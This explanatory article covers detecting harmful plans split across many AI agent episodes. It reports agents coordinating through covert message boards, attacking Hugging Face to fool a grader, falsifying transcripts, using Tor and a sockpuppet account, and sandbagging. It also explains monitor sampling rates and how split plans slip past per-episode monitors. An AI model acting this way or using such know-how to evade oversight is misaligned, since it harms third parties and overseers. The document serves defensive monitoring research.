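# Catching misbehavior that an AI agent splits across many innocuous episodes

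## What it means to split a plan across episodes

Companies that run AI systems use software to search the systems' activity records for signs of harm. Most of this software examines one conversation or task at a time. Somebody can therefore split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless and run them in separate conversations, under separate accounts or on separate copies of the same model, so that no single record contains the plan. Computer security has long dealt with attackers who work slowly and in small amounts to avoid setting off an alarm, and competition authorities have a related problem with cartels whose bids look ordinary one by one. AI agents, which do long pieces of work with little supervision, now pose the same problem.

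An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages until it has finished a task. An episode is one bounded run of an agent, such as a session, a conversation or a task. The model works from its context, which holds the instructions, messages and results of its actions so far, and the system normally clears this context when the episode ends. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances side by side, all with the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A split plan is a harmful plan whose steps are spread across several episodes or instances, and a campaign is all the episodes that belong to that plan. A trace is the stored record of one episode. A monitor is a model or a rule that examines episodes, while they run or afterwards, and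 flags the suspicious ones.

Stein, Brown and colleagues give an example in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. In one conversation, a user asks for a script that encrypts files and saves the key. In another, a user asks for a web page announcing that the reader's files are encrypted and naming a price. Other conversations concern a maintenance notice, an error page for a login form, and instructions for recovering encrypted files. Offices routinely encrypt files to protect backups and laptops, and the web page could be for a staff course on fraud, though it is the request most likely to make a reviewer suspicious. But one person with both the script and the page could use them for extortion. The recovery instructions might be for a victim who has paid, or for an office worker who has lost a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes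 real cases in which criminals used Claude, the company's own model, in pay-or-leak schemes.

Stein and colleagues use the word "witness" for a set of traces that together break a safety rule. A monitor that scores traces one by one needs only one score per trace, but a monitor looking for a witness has to search sets of traces, and there are far more of those. The largest collections in their tests had 600 traces, which can form 179,700 pairs and nearly 36 million triples.

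### Why most monitors judge one episode at a time

A per-episode monitor uses only what one episode contains. Developers build monitors this way partly for convenience, since the monitor can take as input the same context the agent is already working from, and both start afresh when the session closes. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes the guardrails on current agents as resetting in this way.

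The computation required is another reason. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that regrouping all earlier transcripts whenever a new request arrives takes work that grows with the square of their number. They conclude that even comparing the new request with each earlier one takes too much computation at the scale of a large provider. Delay is also a problem, because a user is waiting for an answer and a check that finishes after the last step of an attack cannot prevent it. Azarafrooz makes this complaint about the usual fallback of sending logs to a central store and joining them later. Privacy is a further reason, because pooling episodes requires a provider to keep records for longer and examine different customers' conversations together, which those customers may not have agreed to.

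Splitting also weakens the agent's own refusals, since these depend on the same context. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) broke two harmful objectives into subtasks and gave the subtasks to nine models in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each to a fresh agent. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of what the objective required. Over 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% with fresh agents. The effect was common among the models tested, but splitting made no meaningful difference for some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

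### Who does the splitting

In the most familiar case, a person misusing an agent splits the plan. Isak and Dressman point out that the agent loses its context between sessions but the person does not. The plan stays in the person's head, or in a program that hands out the subtasks, and the person combines the finished pieces on their own machine, where the provider cannot inspect them. The provider is left with signs of a common origin and has to work out which episodes belong together, a task known as linking.

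If the person uses one account, the account name links the episodes. Using many accounts removes that link but tends to leave others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies drawing on Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the evidence connecting the accounts to the companies included correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Content can also link episodes. Brown and colleagues found that people attacking their test system reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. In the ransom example, the script and the web page mention the same key file.

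An agent can also carry a plan forward without a human directing it, if some information remains after its context is cleared. Many agents keep a memory file of notes for later sessions. Azarafrooz lists less obvious places where information can persist, including a file in shared storage, a database row and a queue of scheduled jobs, and observes that these often don't record which prompt a value came from. An agent that looks after an office's file server could, in principle, write the encryption script during one task, leave itself a note, then find the note weeks later and draft the ransom page.

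Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which researchers trained a model to put bugs and flaws into code only after several contexts had shared one memory file. The company's audit for misaligned behavior missed the model, although its monitoring does detect the harmful behavior once it occurs. In such a case, the persistent memory file links the episodes. An investigator who has the file and a record of which episode wrote each line can follow the plan from one episode to the next. Without that record, the investigator may find a plan in the file but not know which episodes took part in it.

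Finally, many instances of one model can coordinate. If they do so by communicating, their messages link the episodes. Anthropic notes that the channels open to its internal agents, such as code changes and staff messages, carry text that monitors or employees read. It expects that somebody would notice a large piece of unusual information reaching hundreds of instances over a few days. It acknowledges that instances might find an unmonitored channel or write in a form nobody can interpret, but considered this risk low for Mythos Preview.

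Instances of a model may be able to act in concert without exchanging messages, because instances with the same weights tend to make the same choices in similar situations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples. When 30 agents started on a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing exercise with no guidance on subject, agents in different runs gave their first story the same title. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with equal wholesale costs, each trying to maximize its own profit, matched prices to the penny even after the experimenters had removed every direct channel. The agents could still see a public list of prices, so this result doesn't separate the effect of similar reasoning from that of signals in the list. The story titles are better evidence of similar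 reasoning, since agents in separate runs presumably had no contact, but choosing a title is harmless.

Instances that coordinate only by reasoning alike send no messages for an investigator to intercept. The only evidence is that the same action turns up more often than independent decisions would produce. Similar reasoning is also a poor way to divide labor. The ransom scheme needs one instance to write the script and another to write the page, and instances that reason alike may well all write the script. Unless their assigned tasks happen to give them different parts, this kind of coordination seems better suited to harms in which every instance does the same small thing.

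### Distinct steps and accumulating harm

The ransom scheme is a stepwise harm because it requires both a script and a demand, and no number of scripts can replace the demand. Isak and Dressman built their detector on this property. They treat the harmful objective T as a set of components, T = c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ, record which components each session has produced, and merge the records for each user. Repeated components count only once. The detector flags the user once the merged record covers a chosen fraction of the components required for some known type of attack.

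Other harms are additive, meaning that they consist of many small damages, none of which is necessary to the result. The main example is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on many tasks and each lapse looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic considers whether a model might do this to safety research, for instance by writing buggy code, taking needlessly long over experiments or exploring unpromising ideas more often than its general ability would predict. Anthropic argues that the lapses would have to be very frequent to do much damage, but that the model would also have to avoid looking so much worse at safety research than at other work that somebody investigates.

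A merged checklist is poorly suited to this case because the hundredth bug adds no new component. Comparing error rates is more promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes serious errors in 5% of its ordinary tasks and 7% of its safety tasks. Over 100 safety tasks, that is about 7 errors instead of the expected 5, a gap that chance alone often produces. Over 10,000 tasks, it is 700 errors instead of 500, a gap about nine times the standard deviation expected from chance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the two kinds of task are equally hard. The second assumption is questionable because safety research may simply be harder. Comparing error rates would also do little to detect the ransom scheme, which could consist of two competently executed episodes among many thousands.

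Any of the splitters can cause either kind of harm. People ran the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, for example, but the harm was largely additive. The companies behind the accounts collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, and they didn't need any particular one.

### Recall, false positives and base rates

Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to be real. The table below uses an invented example with 100,000 accounts, of which 100 take part in split plans (a base rate of 0.1%), and a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

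| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of a split plan | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,079 flagged accounts, 80, or about 7%, belong to a split plan. If one account in ten took part in one, the same monitor would flag 8,000 participating accounts and 900 innocent ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct.

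Published figures also depend on what is counted. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, but they compute false positives per innocent conversation. A customer who holds hundreds of innocent conversations therefore has a much higher chance of being wrongly refused at least once than the quoted rate.

### Four views and where they part

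One view is that judging each episode better is enough, because a plan large enough to matter will probably be visible in at least one trace. Another is that oversight needs cross-episode monitors, which use evidence from several episodes, accounts or instances in a single judgment. A third is that overseers should use screens, as competition authorities do. Screens are statistical tests that flag suspicious patterns across a whole population for investigation but don't prove wrongdoing. A fourth view puts prevention ahead of detection, by making plans hard to split and making it easy for agents and people to report what they notice.

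Supporters of these views disagree about how thinly someone can spread a plan before pooled evidence fails to reveal it. They also disagree about how often each method would flag the innocent, and whether that rate is acceptable. Finally, they disagree about what the people or AI agents being screened will do once they know about the screening.

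## Recorded cases and how each came to light

Four incidents that became public between November 2025 and August 2026 show how people and AI agents have divided harmful work. In two of them, people used AI agents to break into computer systems and divided the work themselves. In the other two, agents in security tests found ways to contact one another and cooperated without instructions to do so. No AI in the four incidents split its own plan into episodes that each looked harmless, although one agent in the last case did something similar with online accounts.

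### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

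The attackers had written software that split each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude instances, called sub-agents. The software tracked the attack's progress, chose the next step and collected results from many sessions, so the overall plan was stored in a program outside the model. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it.

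Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The small size of the tasks accounts for only some of the concealment, because the operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Without that cover story, some of the work would be hard to explain. In one operation, which took two to six hours, Claude copied password records from a victim's database, created an account for getting back in later and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. If a single episode contained all of that, a reviewer who doubted the cover story would have had plenty of evidence of misuse.

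Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, so heavy use may have exposed it. Anthropic doesn't explain what its detector measured or whether it combined evidence from several sessions. Investigators did have to connect accounts afterwards, and they spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. Claude's own notes could have helped them. It kept detailed records of targets, stolen passwords and progress, which the attackers used to resume work and hand it to other teams. Because Claude wrote these notes, their text passed through Anthropic's systems, and the same target appearing in several sessions would link those sessions.

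Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long detection took. The company acknowledges that the attackers got the campaign under way before being noticed. Afterwards it began work on detecting autonomous attacks early and on new ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

### Logs from hackers' own machines

A provider sees only the part of a campaign that runs on its own models, but programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini also leave a history of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of such histories and project files from people doing malicious or questionable work. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed this material online.

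Talos found people "splitting risky actions across multiple sessions and files" and building a tool from its components. The most elaborate example was a toolkit named Hephaestus, which could carry out an intrusion unattended, from the first survey to lasting access. Its makers defined more than a dozen agents with separate roles and wrote 15 playbooks, each covering one stage. They gave no agent the full objective and wrote the instructions in neutral words instead of openly aggressive ones. The operators ran several campaigns over several months and broke into a number of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

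It is hard to tell how much of this success came from splitting the work. Talos reports that one of the most common ways around a model's safeguards was to claim ownership of the target system. Describing the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, also often succeeded. Since unsupported claims like these worked, the models might have done much of the Hephaestus work even if it had not been divided into roles.

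In other logs, harm builds up within a single conversation. A user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to test how well a home network withstood floods of traffic. The model supplied it and began to object only after the tool was working, when the user was troubleshooting connections from what turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A monitor reading the finished conversation would have seen the evidence too late to prevent the model from helping.

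Two other user behaviors in the logs affect how easily a provider can link sessions. One user saved a claim in the model's memory that all targets were approved in advance, so every later session began with it. The claim makes each session look more legitimate, but it also gives them all the same distinctive text, which a provider could search for. Another user switched to an uncensored model after getting refusals, and that model did the work readily. The first provider has the refused requests but no record of what followed.

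These projects came to light because the people running them stored their logs carelessly, and in Hephaestus's case this happened after months of intrusions. A collection like this would miss people who store their logs more carefully, so it can't show how common splitting is.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and at least some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages to all the agents.

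Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

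The agents divided a shared project. Most could already work out the secret strings by a shortcut, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. The grader actually checked only the string. The agents looked for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about how the grader worked. Some agents searched for passwords, some tested weaknesses and a few coordinated. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the others would learn from the result. The agents could take different jobs because they could exchange messages, though they duplicated some work and quarreled over shared equipment.

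Someone reading almost any one of these episodes could have recognized the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's written reasoning: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace joined in. The incident is evidence that instances can coordinate on a large scale, but not that monitors miss harmful plans split into harmless-looking pieces, since the pieces did not look harmless and the monitors best suited to reading them were not running.

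OpenAI had deliberately disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. It also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. It had not extended them to these tests, and says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Its general security tools did run, and they raised several alerts.

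OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In another check, a second model that reviews an agent's actions one by one would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested. Both results support careful judgment of single episodes. But OpenAI ran these checks after the break-in, when it knew what behavior to look for, so the monitors might have done worse at the time.

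According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the July 4 outage that led to the first full security investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board |
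| June 27 | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed under the agents' traffic | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control and took the server offline |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
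| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face |

OpenAI replaced the package server on July 6, which erased the message board, and resumed testing the next day. By the evening of July 8 the agents had built another board, this time writing messages in folder names. They still shared a server and were still being given impossible tasks. The research model had also gone through part of its training while an earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of building another board.

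OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 but didn't learn whose they were until July 20, when OpenAI linked them to the intrusion. That was almost ten weeks after May 12, when an agent left the first note asking others for a file. The two companies identified the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and found the same account in its own investigation.

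If the same people had considered the early signs together, they could have recognized a lasting channel between agents. But the late May sighting did not reach those handling the outage, and the June responders treated the probing as something a security test might well produce. Anthropic predicted that somebody would notice a plan spreading among hundreds of instances. That prediction would have been correct here, but noticing the plan did not lead anyone to stop it. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

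Once investigators knew about the board, linking the episodes was easy. OpenAI searched for transcripts containing the board's address and found 1,196. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Reading the transcripts was harder because many ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them.

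In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of an action, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials of a technique the agents wanted to use to deceive the grader. Still, any cross-episode monitor that works from traces needs those traces to be accurate, and these agents had learned to alter them within days.

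*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case from earlier in the year, in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

### Mythos 5 agents on public repositories

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and had disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

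Coordination between instances was a minor part of this. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used. According to the security company NeuralTrust, some of these later agents took the account's owner for a competitor, while others recognized another instance of themselves. NeuralTrust also reports that one agent wrote ground rules for sharing the account's resources. This resembles the start of the OpenAI message board, but these agents used a public site and did not need a flaw in AISI's systems to reach it.

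A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in one line of activity, and its misbehavior was obvious from its trace. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its challenge. It invented several people to put pressure on the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. After a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to vouch for it. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. In the summary, the agent decides to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two accounts don't appear coordinated.

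Of the four cases, this one comes closest to an AI disguising its own plan by dividing it. The second account looked to the maintainers like an independent reviewer, and a monitor judging that account alone might have found nothing wrong. But AISI had the whole scheme in one trace, including the reason for the delay, because the agent had split its activity across accounts rather than episodes. AISI needed to read only one transcript, while GitHub would have had to link the accounts. The disguise also failed with its intended targets. The member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, and a maintainer refused to accept it.

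AISI found out on July 28, three days after the activity began, through an alert from a general security tool rather than by reading transcripts. The tool had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which the agent had used to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff examined the run responsible, found the malicious code and shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. They then checked all 122 runs for similar behavior, using automated scanning and manual analysis. AISI says that monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

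AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because it may have believed at times that everything was part of the exercise. This uncertainty matters more for judging the agent's intentions than for monitoring, since the fake reviewer and the planned delay were in the transcript regardless of what the agent believed.

### Why an AI's own split plan might be missing

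The agents in the two test incidents hid what they were doing from a grader or from strangers online. At least a fifth of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. All the agents that explained why wanted to deceive the automated grader, not OpenAI's staff. Many also did not alter their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Anthropic's test model with the shared memory file did spread harmful behavior across episodes, but researchers had trained it to do so.

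The absence of such a case here is only weak evidence that none has happened. These incidents came to light through heavy use, exposed logs, an overloaded server, odd credentials and traffic through Tor. An AI that slowly worked through a series of ordinary-looking tasks, within its permissions and without writing down its purpose, might not have produced any of those signs.

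## The view that judging each episode well is enough

A monitor has many chances to catch a model that keeps misbehaving, and it has to succeed only once. Anthropic relies on this reasoning in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The update concerns the company's own staff using the model at work, where the danger is the model pursuing a harmful plan of its own rather than a customer misusing it.

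The argument has three premises: monitors cover most of what the agents do, they recognize most harmful transcripts, and a model that attacks at all will probably attack repeatedly. If all three hold, staff will see at least one attack. They can then search the stored records for similar actions, undo the damage and correct the model's training. Anthropic has not tested how well such investigations work. It also limits the claim to harm that staff can still reverse, because the monitors mostly read records after the agents have acted.

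Anthropic also argues that a model must have much the same aim in many different situations to take a small step now for the sake of a larger one later. The company calls this coherent misalignment. An audit puts the model in many situations, so it has a good chance of encountering such an aim. An audit can more easily miss a harmful tendency that appears only in rare circumstances, but that tendency is poorly suited to a long plan because the same circumstances would have to recur in later episodes.

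The model would also have to keep its aim out of its written reasoning. The SHADE-Arena test gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers the new rate low but the increase notable, and it can't rule out that the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly.

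### Anthropic's monitoring pipeline

Two monitors do the first review. In April, both ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first sees only the agent's output, including its reasoning. Anthropic applies it to all output from the agent programs its staff use most, and to 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The second monitor also sees the prompts. It checks 25% of exchanges in which one of the common agent programs takes an action, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor flags.

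The 25% sample covers far more than a quarter of the agents' work, because most transcripts contain many actions. If the sampling is independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one action in a ten-action transcript is checked, and the prompt for that check normally includes the steps before the action.

A second stage then discards about 95% of the prompt monitor's flags as likely false alarms. A tool summarizes the rest, and researchers read roughly 50 agent records a week. The table gives some of the detection rates that Anthropic published for the two monitors.

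| Material | Output monitor | Monitor that also sees prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena | 96% | 97% |
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test closer to staff use | – | 93% |
| Invented examples of misaligned behavior | 72% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% | 1% |

The 72% and 100% are not directly comparable, because one was measured on invented single outputs and the other on invented whole transcripts. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five harmful transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers' queue. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic also says that its confidence in the pipeline depends partly on the model not knowing how the monitoring works.

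In all these tests, the transcript contained the harmful material. The rates therefore measure how well the monitors recognize a harmful episode, and give little evidence of how well they would catch a harmful plan split across episodes that each look harmless.

The computation needed to check a single conversation is also falling. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other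 methods had missed.

That last result is good evidence for the view, because it means operations big enough to matter have left signs in individual conversations. The 78% and 94% are weaker evidence about splitting. The stronger classifier also judged individual conversations, so a campaign that looked harmless in every one would not count as a miss.

OpenAI has a layered system for its internal traffic too. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes first examine the model's internal activity, then a model reviews behavior, an agent investigates, and an automated investigation follows before people respond.

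### How many times would a model attack?

Anthropic supports the premise about repeated attacks with a short calculation. Suppose a model meets n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(Y = 1) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

where Y is the number of attacks. A model that wanted to attack exactly once would do best to choose p = 1/n, which makes the expected number of attacks one. The formula then becomes

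P(Y = 1) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

With three opportunities, the chance of attacking exactly once is at most 4/9, or 44%. It falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of opportunities n grows. With many opportunities, even a model that attacked at the best possible rate would have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or several times. Anthropic's footnote gives the probability of "never or several" as (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which omits a "1 −" at the front. The percentages it quotes match the corrected formula.

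The 63% chance of at least one attack includes both a single attack and several. With many opportunities and one expected attack, the chances of no attack and of exactly one are each about 37%, and the chance of several is only 26%. If there is at least one attack, there is a 58% chance that it is the only one. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, but the calculation doesn't support this for a model trying to attack once.

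For large n, the answer depends on the expected number of attacks, λ = np. Several attacks are likelier than one when

1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ) > λe^(−λ),

which simplifies to e^λ > 1 + 2λ. This holds when λ is above about 1.26. The premise is therefore reasonable for a model that attacks fairly freely and wrong for one that attacks very rarely.

To include the monitor, let r be the chance that the whole pipeline catches any given attack, and assume that it catches or misses each attack independently of the others. Given at least one attack, the probability that every attack escapes is (e^(−rλ) − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)). The percentages in the next table all assume at least one attack.

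| Expected attacks (λ) | Exactly one attack | All escape if r = 50% | All escape if r = 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 95% | 49% | 10% |
| 1 | 58% | 38% | 6% |
| 3 | 16% | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

If attacks are rare, repetition adds little to the chance of catching the agent, which then depends almost entirely on r, the probability of catching a single attack. The view still holds up fairly well for recognizable attacks if r is high. But r covers every step from sampling an episode to a researcher reviewing it, so it will be lower than the detection rate of either monitor alone.

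Anthropic argues that a real model would not choose its attack rate perfectly. It tested this by asking models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6, and in realistic settings without an obvious source of randomness, all the models tested stopped taking the action. This is reassuring because a model that sets its rate too low will usually never attack. But it doesn't make a rare attacker easier to catch, because at λ = 0.1, a model that does attack has a 95% chance of doing so only once.

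The view also assumes that episodes are independent. Anthropic makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. A shared memory file could have a similar effect if the agent reads in it, during later episodes, that the job is done.

### Plans with no recognizable attack

The calculation counts whole attacks, each of which contains something the monitor can detect, but the steps of a split plan may not. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that each look exactly like ordinary work. At the published rates for ordinary traffic, the prompt monitor would flag about 1% of the steps it checked, and the second stage would discard 95% of those flags. Even if the monitor checked every step, the plan would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once and a 1% chance of a flag passing the second stage, and a researcher who then opened the record would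 find an ordinary task.

Adding steps produces more flags, but the same amount of innocent work would produce just as many. Pooling many steps could help if each were slightly more suspicious than normal. The statistical question is then how weak those signals can become.

Supporters of per-episode judgment can reply that a perfectly split plan is hard to construct, because some step usually has to access the password store, the payment page or the production code. The recorded cases support them. In the espionage campaign run through Claude, single operations contained plenty of evidence, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about attacking Hugging Face. On this view, a developer should improve the monitor until it recognizes the most suspicious step. This works less well for harms in which no step stands out.

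Anthropic came closest to testing such a plan with its memory-file model, which the audit missed and the monitoring pipeline caught. Audits had found the misaligned models in the company's three previous exercises of this kind. This one presumably failed because separate conversations would seldom create the shared history that the misbehavior depended on. The tools that check training data also flagged the data used to produce the model.

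The result supports monitoring real work rather than relying on tests before release, but it is weaker evidence about misbehavior split across episodes. The memory file determined when the model would misbehave, but once it did, the bugs were in a single episode's code, where a monitor could find them. Anthropic also had not trained the model to hide its behavior or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations. A harder test would spread one flaw over several code changes, each correct on its own, and use a model trained to say nothing about the flaw.

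### Sandbagging too frequent to miss

Diffuse sandbagging has no single decisive step, so Anthropic argues that lapses must be very frequent to do much damage. It expects its researchers, who pay close attention to the quality of the model's work, to notice sandbagging on that scale, so the chance of detection rises with the size of the risk.

This argument depends little on the monitors. Anthropic rates monitoring as a "weak" mitigating factor against diffuse sandbagging. It thinks a model that regularly sandbagged would be fairly likely to mention this in its reasoning often enough for someone to catch it. But underperforming is easy and may need no written reasoning, in which case the result would look like an ordinary mistake to a monitor. Anthropic also rates the effect of training on coding and research tasks as "weak". This training rewards good performance on work that can be checked.

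It gives "moderate" ratings to the evidence that the model is not inclined to sandbag and to the fact that staff do not yet trust the model's work without review. Staff check important results and review code to find honest errors, and these checks can also expose deliberate ones. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and staff check less.

For projects that are at least one employee's main priority, the company thinks selective sandbagging is unlikely to produce fundamentally wrong conclusions or to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly. A team's experiments could therefore take three times as long as they should without exceeding that estimate. Such a delay might not be catastrophic on its own, but it would do significant damage across a whole safety program.

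In one test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a worse one to look less suspicious. Reviewers could see this in a single transcript. But when Anthropic tested an automated auditing method on models instructed to behave oddly, the method failed in three of ten cases, and one of those failures involved passive sandbagging that could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

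A researcher who senses that a model has become worse at safety work is comparing its performance over weeks of tasks. The frequency argument therefore relies on evidence from many episodes, even if that evidence is combined only in the researcher's memory. The argument is a good reason to expect that someone will notice severe sandbagging, but not to think that judging each episode separately would reveal it.

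### The August 2026 risk report

The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2. It lists eight routes to serious harm, up from six. The two new routes involve undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic also raised its overall rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The higher rating was partly a precaution. The company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is.

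The reasoning about repeated attacks became an argument with four claims. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times, many attempts will happen where monitors can see them, the monitors will probably detect at least one, and staff will then probably limit the damage. Anthropic restricts this argument to "reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging" from internal use, and argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and may well be caught.

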